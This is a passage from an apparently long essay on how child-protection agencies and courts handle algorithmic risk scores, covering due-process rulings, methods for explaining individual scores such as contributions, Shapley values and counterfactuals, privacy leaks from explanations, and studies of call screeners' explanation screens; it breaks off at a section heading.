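
Winmill's longest ruling, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016), describes how the calculation worked. An assessor filled in a form about a person's needs, and the software adjusted a fixed starting sum for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and continued this way to a total. The arithmetic was simple, and the state could have explained it line by line.

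The tool was also unreliable. The state started with 3,512 records to build it but could use only 733 because so many contained errors or gaps. Its own staff estimated that 10 to 15 percent of people would get budgets too small for their needs. People could at first ask staff to reconsider a budget, and the state raised 62 percent of the budgets it reconsidered before it abolished that step.

Part of the assessment came from a copyrighted booklet in which the assessor scored everyday skills and behaviour. The state let people look at their answers but not copy them, and barred the booklet from appeal hearings. Its publisher feared that releasing the booklet would reduce sales and let people rehearse their answers. Winmill applied the Mathews test and found that the risk of error outweighed these concerns, since an assessor could easily misjudge a skill or add the points wrongly, and a few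 points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill suggested releasing only the pages someone needed, under a court order restricting their use.

The judge also rejected a notice on which assessors could tick a box to show they had "verified" a change in someone's abilities. A person reading it would not know what the assessor had relied on, and so could not dispute it. Before confirming a cut for someone with no family member or guardian to help, the state had to find a competent person who would commit to helping.

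These requirements would be useful to parents, but winning them took years and carrying them out is taking longer. The parties settled in 2016, but the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs, reports in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state has yet to put a fair new system in place and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up.

#### Checking the calculation

The Houston school district rated its teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, computed the ratings and would not disclose its software to the teachers or even to the district. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued.

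In the same 2017 ruling, Judge Stephen Smith distinguished whether a score was calculated correctly from whether it measured good teaching. The teachers lost on the second question because the Constitution requires only that a policy have a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and a government may use what Smith called "blunt tools". A parent who argues that a risk model predicts badly would probably lose for the same reason.

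The teachers did much better on the first question. The district gave them a general description of the method and a list of their pupils, but they could not recalculate their scores, and neither could their expert, who had far more access. Smith relied on an earlier case in which the government dismissed air traffic controllers over drug tests and then could not give them the urine samples to test for themselves. A description of the laboratory's methods had not been enough in that case, and Smith thought the same of the district's description of its statistics.

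The district would not correct a mistake it found in one teacher's score, because that meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and could change everyone else's score. Smith concluded that no teacher could verify her own score without the data behind everyone's. New York City's flags raise a similar problem, because each one depends partly on other families' scores.

Smith did not order SAS to reveal its software. Smith wrote that if an agency's use of a secret algorithm to make serious decisions violates due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The ruling only allowed the teachers' claim to proceed to trial, and the case settled that October, according to Education Week (2017). Other courts therefore do not have to follow it.

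### Scores the deciding official never saw

In all these cases the official who decided had the hidden material or a result computed from it.

| Case | What the affected person could not see or use | What the deciding official had |
|---|---|---|
| *Greene* | Confidential evidence against him | That evidence |
| *Gardner* | Part of the background report | The whole report |
| *Loomis* | The method behind the score | The score |
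| *K.W.* | The scored booklet, at a hearing | The budget computed from it |
| *Houston* | The software and the other teachers' data | The rating |

A judge in Allegheny County who decides whether to remove a child normally has neither the score nor the method used to calculate it. In New York City, even the specialists who review flagged cases do not see the scores. The agency can therefore argue that the withheld score played no part in the decision because, whatever prompted the investigation, the judge relies on evidence that the parent's lawyer can see and challenge.

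This is a good argument about the judge's decision. An anonymous tip can lead the police to a burglar, and the prosecutor can then prove the burglary without it. If a caseworker finds a small child alone in an unheated house, the child is in danger whether the score was 3 or 20. A rule that invalidated the removal because of a faulty score could send the child back to that danger.

The comparison with a criminal case helps the agency less on other points. A defendant can ask a judge whether the police had good enough grounds for a search, and the judge may exclude the evidence if they did not, but a parent who does not know about the score cannot ask the equivalent question. In New York, she is unlikely to learn of it even from the material the agency hands over for family court.

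Giving reasons later also doesn't undo the investigation. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court could accept a later hearing because the government would repay whatever it had wrongly withheld. If the investigation was a mistake, the agency can't take back the weeks of visits or the call to the child's school. A finding of neglect wouldn't explain why the agency chose this family over another. Because longer, closer investigations usually find more, families the model selects may end up with more evidence against them than similar families it doesn't select.

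Whether later reasons make up for withholding a score seems to depend on how the score was used. The Wisconsin court accepted that COMPAS was only one factor because the trial judge had given other reasons for the sentence. Houston also said its ratings were only one factor, but Judge Smith did not believe it after looking at the district's targets and dismissal letters. A court that examined risk scores in the same way would probably treat removals differently from decisions to investigate. In Allegheny County, caseworkers make their recommendations without the score, so independent evidence should be enough to justify a removal. To justify a decision to investigate, the county would have to explain why its software sets a default that staff must override. New York's agency would find it hardest to call the score one factor among several, since it relies mostly on the score to choose which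 cases its specialists review.

### General reasons or individual ones

Legal scholars disagree about how much an agency should have to explain. Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems bypass two kinds of protection. Programmers who turn a policy into code can change the rules without the public consultation that new rules normally require. The system may then decide a person's case without leaving a record that would let anyone challenge the result. Citron proposed keeping audit trails that record how a system reached each decision and requiring hearing officers to explain in detail how they relied on the system.

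Citron also criticised how courts apply the Mathews test. They usually weigh a safeguard's cost against its value in a single case, but an error in code affects everyone the system processes. Paying an expert to examine a model may seem too expensive for one parent's case, even though the findings could help thousands of families. In Allegheny County's tool, for example, the same fault caused many of the wrong scores.

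Cary Coglianese and David Lehr take a more relaxed view in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public look inside government, from "reasoned transparency", which requires government to justify what it does. They argue that American law mostly demands reasoned transparency. An agency could meet that demand by explaining what its algorithm predicts, why that serves a lawful purpose, what data the algorithm uses and how the agency tested it. The agency would not usually have to publish the code or trace how the algorithm reached each individual result.

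General reasons of this kind would be a large improvement for most families, who now get nothing. They would also let the public debate whether an agency should predict removal or use jail records. But a mother could not learn from them whether the agency had mixed up her file with someone else's. The Idaho and Houston judges found general descriptions inadequate for this reason, though in those cases people were losing care or jobs. For a routine home visit, where courts may not recognise any deprivation, general reasons may be all that due process requires.

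Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that even a full account of a model may leave out what matters. They distinguish models whose rules people cannot understand from models whose rules people can understand but see no reason for. One version of New York's model counted how many minutes past calls about a child had lasted. ACS could explain exactly how much the minutes added to a family's score, and a parent would still not know whether it was reasonable to count them. Selbst and Barocas therefore want designers to document why they chose the outcome, the data and the rules.

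The juvenile probation records in the Allegheny tool raise the same problem. Listing them among the reasons for a mother's score would be accurate, but it would not tell her why the county uses records that barely improve the model, which only the county can explain.

### The gist of the case

English law offers a compromise between disclosing everything and disclosing nothing. In *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993), prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder challenged how the Home Secretary decided how long they must serve as punishment. He consulted the judges but did not tell the prisoners what the judges had recommended or why. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the Home Secretary must tell the prisoners what the judges had advised, let them respond in writing, and give reasons for departing from that advice.

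Lord Mustill, who gave the main judgment, reasoned that people can seldom respond usefully without knowing what counts against them, so fairness will very often require telling them "the gist of the case which he has to answer". This summary of the points against them can leave out the names of informants and much of the underlying detail. He also said that English law had no general duty to give reasons, and that what fairness requires depends on the decision. People may get to respond before a decision or afterwards, when they can still ask for it to be changed.

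*Doody* does not bind American courts, but its approach is close to Judge Winmill's limited release of the Idaho booklet and to the rule in *Mathews* that let a friend read the medical file. It would also answer most of the agencies' objections. For example, after closing its investigation, the agency could write to the seven-year-old's mother that a model had ranked her household 17 out of 20, mainly because of four earlier reports, and that records about another adult had also raised the score. She could then check whether there had been four reports. The agency would not have to say who made them, or that the other adult was her former partner and the records came from a drug treatment clinic.

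The letter would give her less than the Houston teachers wanted, since she still could not recalculate the score. She would also have to trust the agency's account of the other adult's records unless it allowed her lawyer to inspect them. To be useful, the summary must describe her own case. If the agency wrote only that the model considers "family history and other factors", it would repeat the mistake Idaho made in its notice.

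## How to explain one family's score

An agency that tells a mother her score is high "mainly" because of four earlier reports needs a calculation to support the word "mainly". The calculation is simple arithmetic for some models, but for others researchers have devised several methods, which can give different results for the same family.

### Adding up the contributions

The Colorado model and version 2 of the Allegheny tool are both logistic models, which turn a weighted total of recorded facts into a probability. Statisticians call that total the log-odds. If p is the probability, then:

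ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50 percent, and negative log-odds mean a lower probability. A recorded fact's contribution is how much it raised or lowered the family's log-odds compared with a reference family. It equals the fact's weight times the difference between the family's value for that fact and the reference family's value.

In this invented example, an agency flags every child whose probability of removal is 35 percent or more. For a four-year-old whose household has no earlier reports, jail bookings or treatment records, the model gives log-odds of −2.0, a probability of 11.9 percent. The hungry seven-year-old's household has all three kinds of record, including the mother's jail booking and the father's treatment record.

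| | Contribution | Running total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference family | | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Earlier reports | +0.8 | −1.2 | 23.1% |
| Mother's jail booking | +0.5 | −0.7 | 33.2% |
| Father's treatment record | +0.4 | −0.3 | 42.6% |
| Child's age | −0.2 | −0.5 | 37.8% |

The child scores 37.8 percent, so the agency flags the case. The contributions in the second column stay the same whatever order the agency lists them in, but the percentages depend on the order. The booking raises the probability by about 10 percentage points in this table. If it came first, it would raise it by only about 6, from 11.9 to 18.2 percent. If the agency told the mother "your booking added 10 points," that figure would depend on where the agency had placed the booking in its list.

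Each fact's contribution also depends on the reference family. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) compares each fact with its average value instead of with a family that has no records. Suppose one household in five has a booking. The mother's booking then contributes 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, and every household without a booking gets a contribution of −0.1. Deleting her booking would still lower her total by 0.5, so that is the figure she needs if she thinks the booking is a mistake.

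### What would have changed the flag

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the score would have been different if certain facts had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

Without the booking, the seven-year-old would score 26.9 percent, below the 35 percent threshold, and the agency would not flag the case. The score would also be below the threshold without the treatment record (28.9 percent) or without the earlier reports (21.4 percent). Removing any one of these three records is enough because the child's log-odds are only 0.12 above the threshold of −0.62.

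*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient ones. Each of the three records here is a sufficient reason, since changing it alone would remove the flag, but none is necessary, since changing either of the others would also remove it. If the agency told the mother only about the booking, she would probably conclude that the booking was the reason for the flag.

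Wachter and colleagues give three purposes for an explanation: helping people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what they could change to get a better result. The third purpose suits a loan applicant better than a parent. "Without the treatment record we would not have flagged you" sounds like advice to stay away from treatment, and Allegheny's former director feared that parents would draw that conclusion. Counterfactuals are more useful for correcting errors. If the booking belongs to another woman with the same name, the agency can see from the 26.9 percent that it would not have flagged the case with the right information.

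American credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, in practice up to four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two methods for choosing these reasons that official guidance has suggested since 1985. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below applicants who only just passed, or below all applicants. Neither method refers to the threshold. The lender also need not say which way a factor counted, so a letter may list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

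Counterfactuals and principal reasons can select different facts. Methods for finding counterfactuals usually look for the smallest or easiest change, and Barocas and colleagues warn that this can hide the fact that a decision depended mostly on something the person cannot change. Principal reasons are the facts that counted most. They seem the better choice for a parent who wants to know what the agency held against her, provided the agency also says which way each fact counted.

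### Models that are not simple sums

In a random forest, such as New York City's original model, the effect of one fact can depend on the others. Suppose the invented agency changes its model so that a booking and a treatment record in the same household add an extra 0.3 to the log-odds. The seven-year-old's log-odds rise to −0.2, a probability of 45 percent, and the agency has to divide the extra 0.3 between the two records.

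If it adds the booking first, the booking contributes 0.5 and the treatment record 0.7. In the opposite order, the treatment record contributes 0.4 and the booking 0.8. The Shapley value of a fact is its average contribution over all possible orders, which gives 0.65 for the booking and 0.55 for the treatment record. Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, devised the method in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In symbols:

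φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, S is a set of facts that does not include fact i, |S| is the number of facts in that set, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only those facts. The sum runs over every possible S. The method measures how much the output changes when fact i is added to each set, then takes a weighted average of the changes. Each set's weight is the probability that exactly those facts come before fact i in a random order.

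Lundberg and Lee based a widely used method called SHAP on Shapley values. They proved that only these values meet three conditions together. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing fact must have a contribution of zero, and a fact's contribution must not fall if the model changes but relies on that fact at least as much as before.

A score can still have more than one correct explanation because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof takes v(S) as given. A model cannot run with blanks, so the software fills in the facts that are not in S, usually with values from other families. The designers choose those families. Even one earlier report counts heavily against the mother when she is compared with all families in the county, where a report is unusual, but it may hardly count when she is compared with families who have just been reported.

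The other difficulty is the calculation. New York's earlier model had 279 variables, so the sum for a single fact has 2²⁷⁸ terms, a number with 84 digits. Faster exact methods exist for models made of decision trees. For other models, the software uses only a sample of the sets and filled-in values, so its answer can change from one run to the next.

### Models simple enough to read

Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. In the invented agency's original model, every contribution is a multiple of 0.1, so the agency could print the model as a scoring system with whole-number points. Earlier reports would add 8 points, a booking 5, and a treatment record 4, while being seven years old would subtract 2. The child would have 15 points, and the agency would flag anyone with 14 or more.

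| Points | 0 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of removal | 11.9% | 18.2% | 26.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 50% |

A parent could check this by hand. She could see that the booking added 5 points to her score, which would be 10 without it. Real weights are rarely whole numbers, and rounding them can make a model slightly less accurate. Workers at most American agencies are used to this format from their manual tools.

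A model can be a simple sum and still be too long to read. According to Allegheny County DHS, the designers of version 2 started with 451 variables, and the LASSO kept 126 of them. They also tried a random forest and other more complex methods, and considered accuracy, how the model performed for Black and other children, and how easily the county could maintain it. A statistician can read 126 weights, but few parents would read them all, so somebody would have to decide which ones to show them.

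Chor and colleagues argue that decisions this serious should use predictions only from models people can understand. They cite a proprietary model that Illinois abandoned after it labelled too many children high-risk and missed some who were later severely harmed. A readable model could have made the same mistakes, but caseworkers would have had a better chance of seeing why.

Selbst and Barocas pointed out that the weights do not show why a fact is in the model. The reason may be weak. The ACLU found a footnote in which the designers of the first version of Allegheny's model called their cutoff for selecting facts "rather arbitrary" and said they had reached it by trial and error. That cutoff could have decided whether a family's benefits history or mental health diagnoses counted, so a full answer to a parent who asks why they counted might have to include it.

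### Records that overlap

Families with many earlier reports usually have many earlier investigations too. Suppose the two records almost always appear together. A model could give reports and investigations weights of 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 1.2 and −0.4, and almost every family would get nearly the same score. But depending on the weights, a mother would be told that the reports alone raised her score, that both records raised it equally, or that having been investigated lowered it.

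The LASSO tends to keep one of two overlapping facts and drop the other. If a county refits its model every few years, the reason it gives a family could change from reports to investigations even though nothing in the family's life has changed. The simplest remedy is to group such records. In all three versions, the family's past contact with the agency added 0.8, and that description is also easier for a parent to understand.

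Shapley values can also mislead when records are linked, because filling in missing facts can create families that could not exist. The software might combine one family's five reports in the past year with another family's zero reports in the past three years. *RelShap* (2026) tests the effect with an invented loan model that has access to age and life stage. The model uses life stage only when it contradicts age, which never happens with a real applicant. A method that includes impossible applicants can therefore give life stage credit for predictions it never affected. *RelShap* proposes a method that accounts for such links.

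*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that the Shapley values of two facts can differ even as the facts become copies of each other. This problem comes from the method and can occur even when the agency's records are perfect.

### Different methods and repeated runs

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one person's result from one model, and the methods disagreed about which facts mattered most. In a well-known German credit dataset with 20 facts about each applicant, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual. They also compared two models that agreed on 94 percent of their diabetes predictions and found that the explanations could differ even where the predictions matched.

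They conclude that such explanations do not work when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, because the person giving it can choose the version that is hardest to challenge. Child protection agencies may reply that they and the parents both want the child to be safe, which is often true at the start of a case but much less so once the agency asks a court to remove the child. An agency could reduce suspicion by publicly choosing its explanation method before it scores anyone. Barocas and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, disclosing the method.

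Even a single method can give different explanations of the same score. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model's prediction for the same person, each time using a different sample of other people to fill in the missing facts. In one example, the top three reasons for a refusal of credit were entirely different in two of the runs. In a larger credit dataset, with a neural network as the model, the most important fact differed in 43 percent of pairs of runs.

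The instability varied a lot. In two smaller datasets, the leading fact stayed the same in about 96 or 97 percent of runs, although retraining the model often changed the explanations. Confident predictions did not always have stable explanations. Replacing the sample with a small set of typical cases made the runs agree, but the answers could be far from those calculated with the full data. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting results from several runs. When explaining a score to a parent, the agency could name only the reasons that appear in nearly every run.

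None of these experiments used child protection records. Their results matter less for a logistic model, because the agency can calculate each factor's contribution exactly once it has chosen a reference family. They would matter for a model like New York's random forest, unless the agency used an exact method for trees.

A stable explanation can still mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts heart disease. Among patients similar to one patient, SHAP values for age rose with age, so a doctor would expect that patient's predicted risk to rise with age too. When the researchers increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell, probably because the contributions of other facts changed as well. They show that a SHAP value behaves as people expect only if the model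 is a sum of separate effects, at least approximately and for similar people.

One proposal is that whoever provides an explanation should also state, on a card, what the reader may conclude from it. The invented agency could write that removing the booking would have taken the case below the threshold, but that one more record worth 0.4 would put it back above. The agency can check this because it has the model, but the mother cannot.

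### Records that are permanent, missing or about another child

Counterfactuals are least useful when the decisive fact is permanent, like the mother's booking. In the invented example, only the child's age will change by itself. "Your score would have been lower if your son had been older" is accurate, but she can't act on it. The agency should still tell her about permanent facts, because she may want to object to the policy of counting such old records, and she can do that only if she knows about them.

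An explanation also has to identify which child's score it concerns, because Allegheny County displays only the highest one in the household. This makes counterfactuals harder as well. If two siblings score 18 and 19, correcting an error in the higher-scoring child's record may leave the family with the high-risk label because of the other child's score.

Missing records are easy to overlook because a model often treats a blank as a zero. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, studied an agency in the Midwest whose caseworkers were supposed to complete risk assessments when families entered and left its programme. Some assessments were missing because parents had refused or were in hospital, in jail or out of state. Others were missing because caseworkers had skipped families with low needs. A blank could therefore mean that a family was doing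 well or that a parent had disappeared. The researchers had case notes for 277 families but complete scores from both kinds of assessment for only 133.

An explanation can reveal a missing record if it gives the values the model used as well as how much each contributed to the score. During Allegheny County's technical fault, the software entered zeros for some records that existed. A list of contributions alone would have accurately explained the wrong score, but it would not have shown the zeros. A parent who read "earlier reports: 0" and knew there had been four would have noticed the mistake at once, and could have reported it if she was willing.

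### Mistaking a contribution for a cause

The treatment record adds 0.4 to the child's log-odds, but this does not mean that the father's treatment put the child at risk. In the old cases used to build the model, children in households with treatment records were removed more often. The cause could be addiction, the attention that comes with using a public service, or something else the records do not show. Similarly, Chor and colleagues write that heavy policing of a neighbourhood may lead to more hotline calls even if children there are no more likely to be abused than children elsewhere.

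Counterfactuals are easy to misread in the same way because they sound like statements about what would happen. Wachter and colleagues make clear that their counterfactuals do not depend on knowing what causes what. They describe only what the model would have returned for different inputs. If the father stopped treatment tomorrow, the record would remain and the child might be less safe. Caseworkers could make this mistake as easily as parents, and it would be more serious if they held a father's decision to seek help against him.

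A correct list of contributions also doesn't show that the model predicts well. Moon and colleagues used the assessment scores to predict whether children would return to their parents. Their best model was right 86.4 percent of the time, largely because most children did go home. It identified only 16.7 percent of the children who did not, slightly fewer than the 20 percent expected from random guessing. The researchers could have calculated contributions for each of those predictions, and every list would have looked as authoritative as one from a good model.

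### What an explanation gives away

Some explanations of a withheld score reveal roughly what it is. If the invented agency tells the mother that it would not have flagged her case without the booking, she knows that her score was at least 35 percent. If her lawyer also knows that a booking adds 0.5, he or she can work out that the score was below 47 percent. The same statement about the treatment record, which adds 0.4, would lower that limit to about 45 percent. In Allegheny County, where the high-risk label requires a score of 18 or more, telling a parent that one record caused the label would narrow the score to 18, 19 or 20.

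Full contributions reveal even more, because adding them to the reference family's total gives the exact score. That total is the same for everyone, so even if the agency kept it secret, a lawyer who learned one client's score and contributions could find it by subtraction. The lawyer could then work out the score of every other client who had a list of contributions.

Listing contributions also makes it harder to protect the father's privacy. Even a vague phrase like "records about another adult" points to him if he is the only other adult in the household. If the agency left his records out, the contributions would not add up and the mother might notice the gap. The agency reveals the least about him if it gives her own records in full and says that the model also uses records about other people in the household, without saying whether those records raised or lowered the score.

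An outsider may also be able to use explanations to find out whose records were used to build the model. A child protection model is trained on past cases, so identifying a family's records would reveal that an agency had once dealt with them. *Explanations Leak* (2026) finds that counterfactuals make such attacks easier and weaken the protection from adding random noise during training. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes earlier work that reconstructed people's private information from their Shapley values. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes research in which these attacks succeeded more often against interpretable models than against black-box ones.

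These attacks mainly threaten online services that outsiders can query. An attacker learns very little from a single letter to one parent. A website where parents could edit their details and see the score change would be riskier, and Barocas and colleagues warn that enough answers of this kind could let someone rebuild the model. A public agency has less reason than a lender to fear that, since it has no competitors, but it would have more reason to fear the exposure of its former cases.

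### What an agency can say without the number

The possible disclosures run roughly from the least revealing to the most.

| Disclosure | What the invented agency could write | What it reveals about the score |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | "We use a risk score to choose cases for extra review." | Nothing |
| Individual notice | "We calculated a score for your household." | Nothing, if every scored family gets the letter |
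| Principal reasons | "The reports we had received about your family counted most." | Which records mattered most |
| The gist | "Your score was high, mainly because of four earlier reports. Your jail booking in 2011 also raised it." | That it was high, and why |
| Counterfactual | "Without the booking we would not have flagged your case." | That it passed the threshold, and roughly by how much |
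| Full contributions | "Earlier reports +0.8, booking +0.5, treatment record +0.4, age −0.2." | The exact score, to anyone who knows the reference total |

General notice lets parents and lawyers ask questions, but it does not help anyone find an error. Individual notice is only slightly better. If the agency writes only to flagged families, it also tells them they passed the threshold.

The principal reasons for a score are the first disclosure that could help a parent find a mistake in her file, and the first that some agencies may be unable to make. Grimon and Mills report that the full list of facts the Colorado designers considered is public, but a letter naming the facts that counted most could breach the confidentiality agreement about the final model. Before signing a contract, agencies that want to explain scores should settle whether they can disclose these reasons.

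The gist is probably the best choice for most families, since the mother can check it and it doesn't have to expose the father. It tells her that her score was high, which some agencies would rather not say, but an agency that has flagged her case can hardly give her an honest reason without saying so.

The mother would learn more about the score from a counterfactual than from the gist, but she may learn less about her file, since a counterfactual can include one record and omit the others. It works better as a reply to her than as the first letter. Once she has shown that the booking was not hers, the agency can recalculate the score and tell her whether the corrected score would still have flagged her case.

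Full contributions make most sense for a lawyer or expert who has promised to keep other people's records confidential. There is then little point in withholding the score itself, because the recipient can calculate it, and "37.8 percent, with a threshold of 35" is easier to understand than a list of log-odds.

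## Explanation interfaces for workers and families

Researchers have mostly designed explanations of risk scores for call screeners, who can already see the score. In studies with parents, researchers have tended to ask whether agencies should calculate scores at all.

### Sibyl, a set of screens for call screeners

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe the explanation screens they built with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. It is probably Larimer County, because they thank its staff. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, was also introducing the county's predictive risk model, a LASSO formula whose designers started with 461 facts.

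The researchers began in December 2019 by watching screening teams work for two days without the model. The teams spent five to ten minutes on each report, much of it weighing "risk factors", which made abuse seem more likely, against "protective factors", such as a trusted adult in the child's life.

Three teams then reviewed seven to nine old reports each, this time with a score. Like the Douglas County teams, they tended to ignore a score that contradicted their own view or guess at a reason for it. One team said it did not know enough about the score to use it properly: "Wish we knew how we got to the score." In interviews, the screeners said they wanted to know how much each fact counted, and some asked what could change to reduce a child's risk.

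The researchers designed five views in response. They later tested four of them with 13 screeners and with 12 data or social scientists who had no experience of child protection.

| View | What it shows | Share of case reviews in which screeners found it helpful | Share for the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | The contribution of each fact to this child's score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
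| Factor Distributions | What earlier children with the same score had in common, and how many the agency removed | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if some facts were different | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Global Factor Importance | Which facts matter most to the model overall | 0% | 0% |
| Similar Cases | What happened to earlier children with similar records | Not tested | Not tested |

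Case-Specific Details is a list of facts with a bar beside each one. A red bar pointing right means the fact raised the score, and a blue bar pointing left means the fact lowered it. The researchers used the screeners' own terms for risk and protection instead of "positive" and "negative", because a "positive" contribution is bad news for the family.

The screeners had doubts about the other views even before the test. They worried that people would read the Sandbox as advice on what a family should change. They thought Similar Cases could lead to bias, because their training discourages them from deciding one case by its resemblance to another. The researchers dropped that view from the test. The screeners also thought the two views of the whole model contained too much to read during a decision and would suit training better.

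In the test, each participant saw seven reports. The allegations came from real calls, with the names changed, but the researchers generated artificial family records to protect privacy. Participants without child protection experience said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for the screeners. One inexperienced participant had no idea what was going on in a report and decided to "completely defer to the model here". A judge or lawyer who is new to risk scores might do the same.

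These results show what people liked. Evidence that their decisions improved would be stronger. Zytek and colleagues could not tell whether the participants' decisions were right, because the records were artificial. The screeners' most common reason for trusting the model was that its score matched their own view. If workers like an explanation because it confirms what they already think, it will not help them catch many of their mistakes.

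The complaints about the first version are probably more useful to anyone who has to write to a parent. It listed more than 400 facts, many of which contributed nothing to the score, so the researchers cut the default list to ten. It also listed a child's age twice, as a number and as an age group, and the two could have very different bars, so the researchers merged them and added up their contributions. Some participants found "true" and "false" hard to interpret, so "Child has siblings: false" became "Child does not have siblings".

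Better wording could not fix every problem. One bar showed that a family's risk score was lower because two parents had no recorded date of birth, and a participant could not believe this was protective. In the model, a missing date may have served as a sign that the parents had little contact with public agencies. The explanation was accurate, but it would make a parent doubt the whole score, and that doubt might be justified.

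Sibyl does not seem to have become a standard part of these tools. Vaithianathan's research centre also built the software for the Colorado trial, according to Grimon and Mills, and that software showed scores without the reasons for them.

### What Allegheny's screeners believed about the score

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. Over two visits, they watched the staff take calls and make decisions, then interviewed them. The county publishes technical documents about its tool online, but it told its screeners little because it feared they would alter their entries to get the score they wanted.

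The staff remembered some training in how to run the tool, but they mostly had to guess how it reached a score. One screener compared using it to "religious faith". Some staff bet on what a score would be before it appeared, and colleagues discussed puzzling scores. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 without any apparent change in the information.

Many of their guesses were right, but some were wrong in ways that would matter to a family.

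| What some workers believed | What the model did at the time |
|---|---|
| More earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
| The more people on a report, the higher the score | True for parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims, but a larger number of children lowered it |
| Using public services raises the score | Substance abuse records raised it slightly and records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly. Welfare records had not counted since November 2018 |
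| The new allegation has little or no effect | The broad type of allegation had counted since 2018 |

The belief about large families is understandable, because the software shows only the highest score in the household. The belief about public services could do more harm, because a mother who heard from a screener that her benefits had raised her score might give them up for no reason.

The workers wanted much the same information a parent would want. One screener asked for "the top three things influencing the score". Others wanted to know whose records had counted, and one wondered whether a dead relative could still affect a child's score. In one case, a screener thought the score was high mainly because it included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child.

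### Ten ideas for a better screen

In a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 of the county's screeners and supervisors up to ten ideas for changing the software. Not everyone saw every idea, so the number of responses to each is small.

All eight workers who considered it liked the idea of removing or adding facts and seeing a new score. They wanted this both to understand the model and to correct it. A supervisor asked how to allow for a father who went to jail ten years ago and is now "a productive citizen". Two screeners suggested showing their supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, and a supervisor wanted screeners to explain each change in writing. These safeguards would reduce the temptation to adjust a score until it fits a decision. They would also help a parent, who could learn that a worker had already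 discounted an old record.

Six of eight workers liked a screen that listed the facts the model had used next to relevant facts it had not used. The second list could also help parents. If the letter to the seven-year-old's mother said that the model had no data on who currently lived in the home, she would know to tell someone that her former partner had moved out.

Workers also wanted more detail than a list of facts provides. The researchers' example described a report as the mother's fourth. One screener pointed out that all four could concern the same incident or come from two people who kept reporting each other in a quarrel. A letter that gives "four earlier reports" as the main reason for a score has the same weakness. It should at least say how many separate incidents the reports concerned and whether the agency found anything.

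The workers were less enthusiastic about statistical ideas. A curve showing the range of possible scores confused one screener, and two supervisors said they would read only the peak. Six of the nine workers thought the outcomes of similar past cases would be of some use, but a supervisor objected, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor." A parent could reasonably make the same objection to the score, since it is also based on comparing her family with earlier ones.

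Explanations can also make workers' decisions worse. Kawakami and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw an explanation relied more on a computer's answer, even when it contained large errors that they might otherwise have noticed. The Allegheny screeners caught many wrong scores without any explanation. Before adding a list of reasons to the screen, the county should test whether it makes them less alert to errors.

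### Letting a language model write the explanation

Kawakami and colleagues also asked four workers to imagine a tool that could answer questions in conversation. A language model, the software behind chatbots, could now do this and turn a table of contributions into a letter in plain English.

The letter could go wrong in at least three ways. The language model might copy a number wrongly or say that a record raised the score when the record lowered it. It might leave out a record that counted heavily. Or it might describe a record that contributed to the score as a cause of the risk, for example by writing that the mother's jail booking "put your son at risk". A simple program could catch most errors of the first two types by checking the letter against the table, but a person would have to read the letter to catch the third reliably.

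For a first letter, an agency probably doesn't need a language model. A form with blanks for the main reasons would give every family the same lawyer-approved wording. A language model would be more useful for answering the mother's questions afterwards, but it could make up an answer to a question the table does not cover, such as whether the agency plans to take her son. The model should not have access to the father's records, because the mother might get them by asking the right question.

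### What parents and communities say they want

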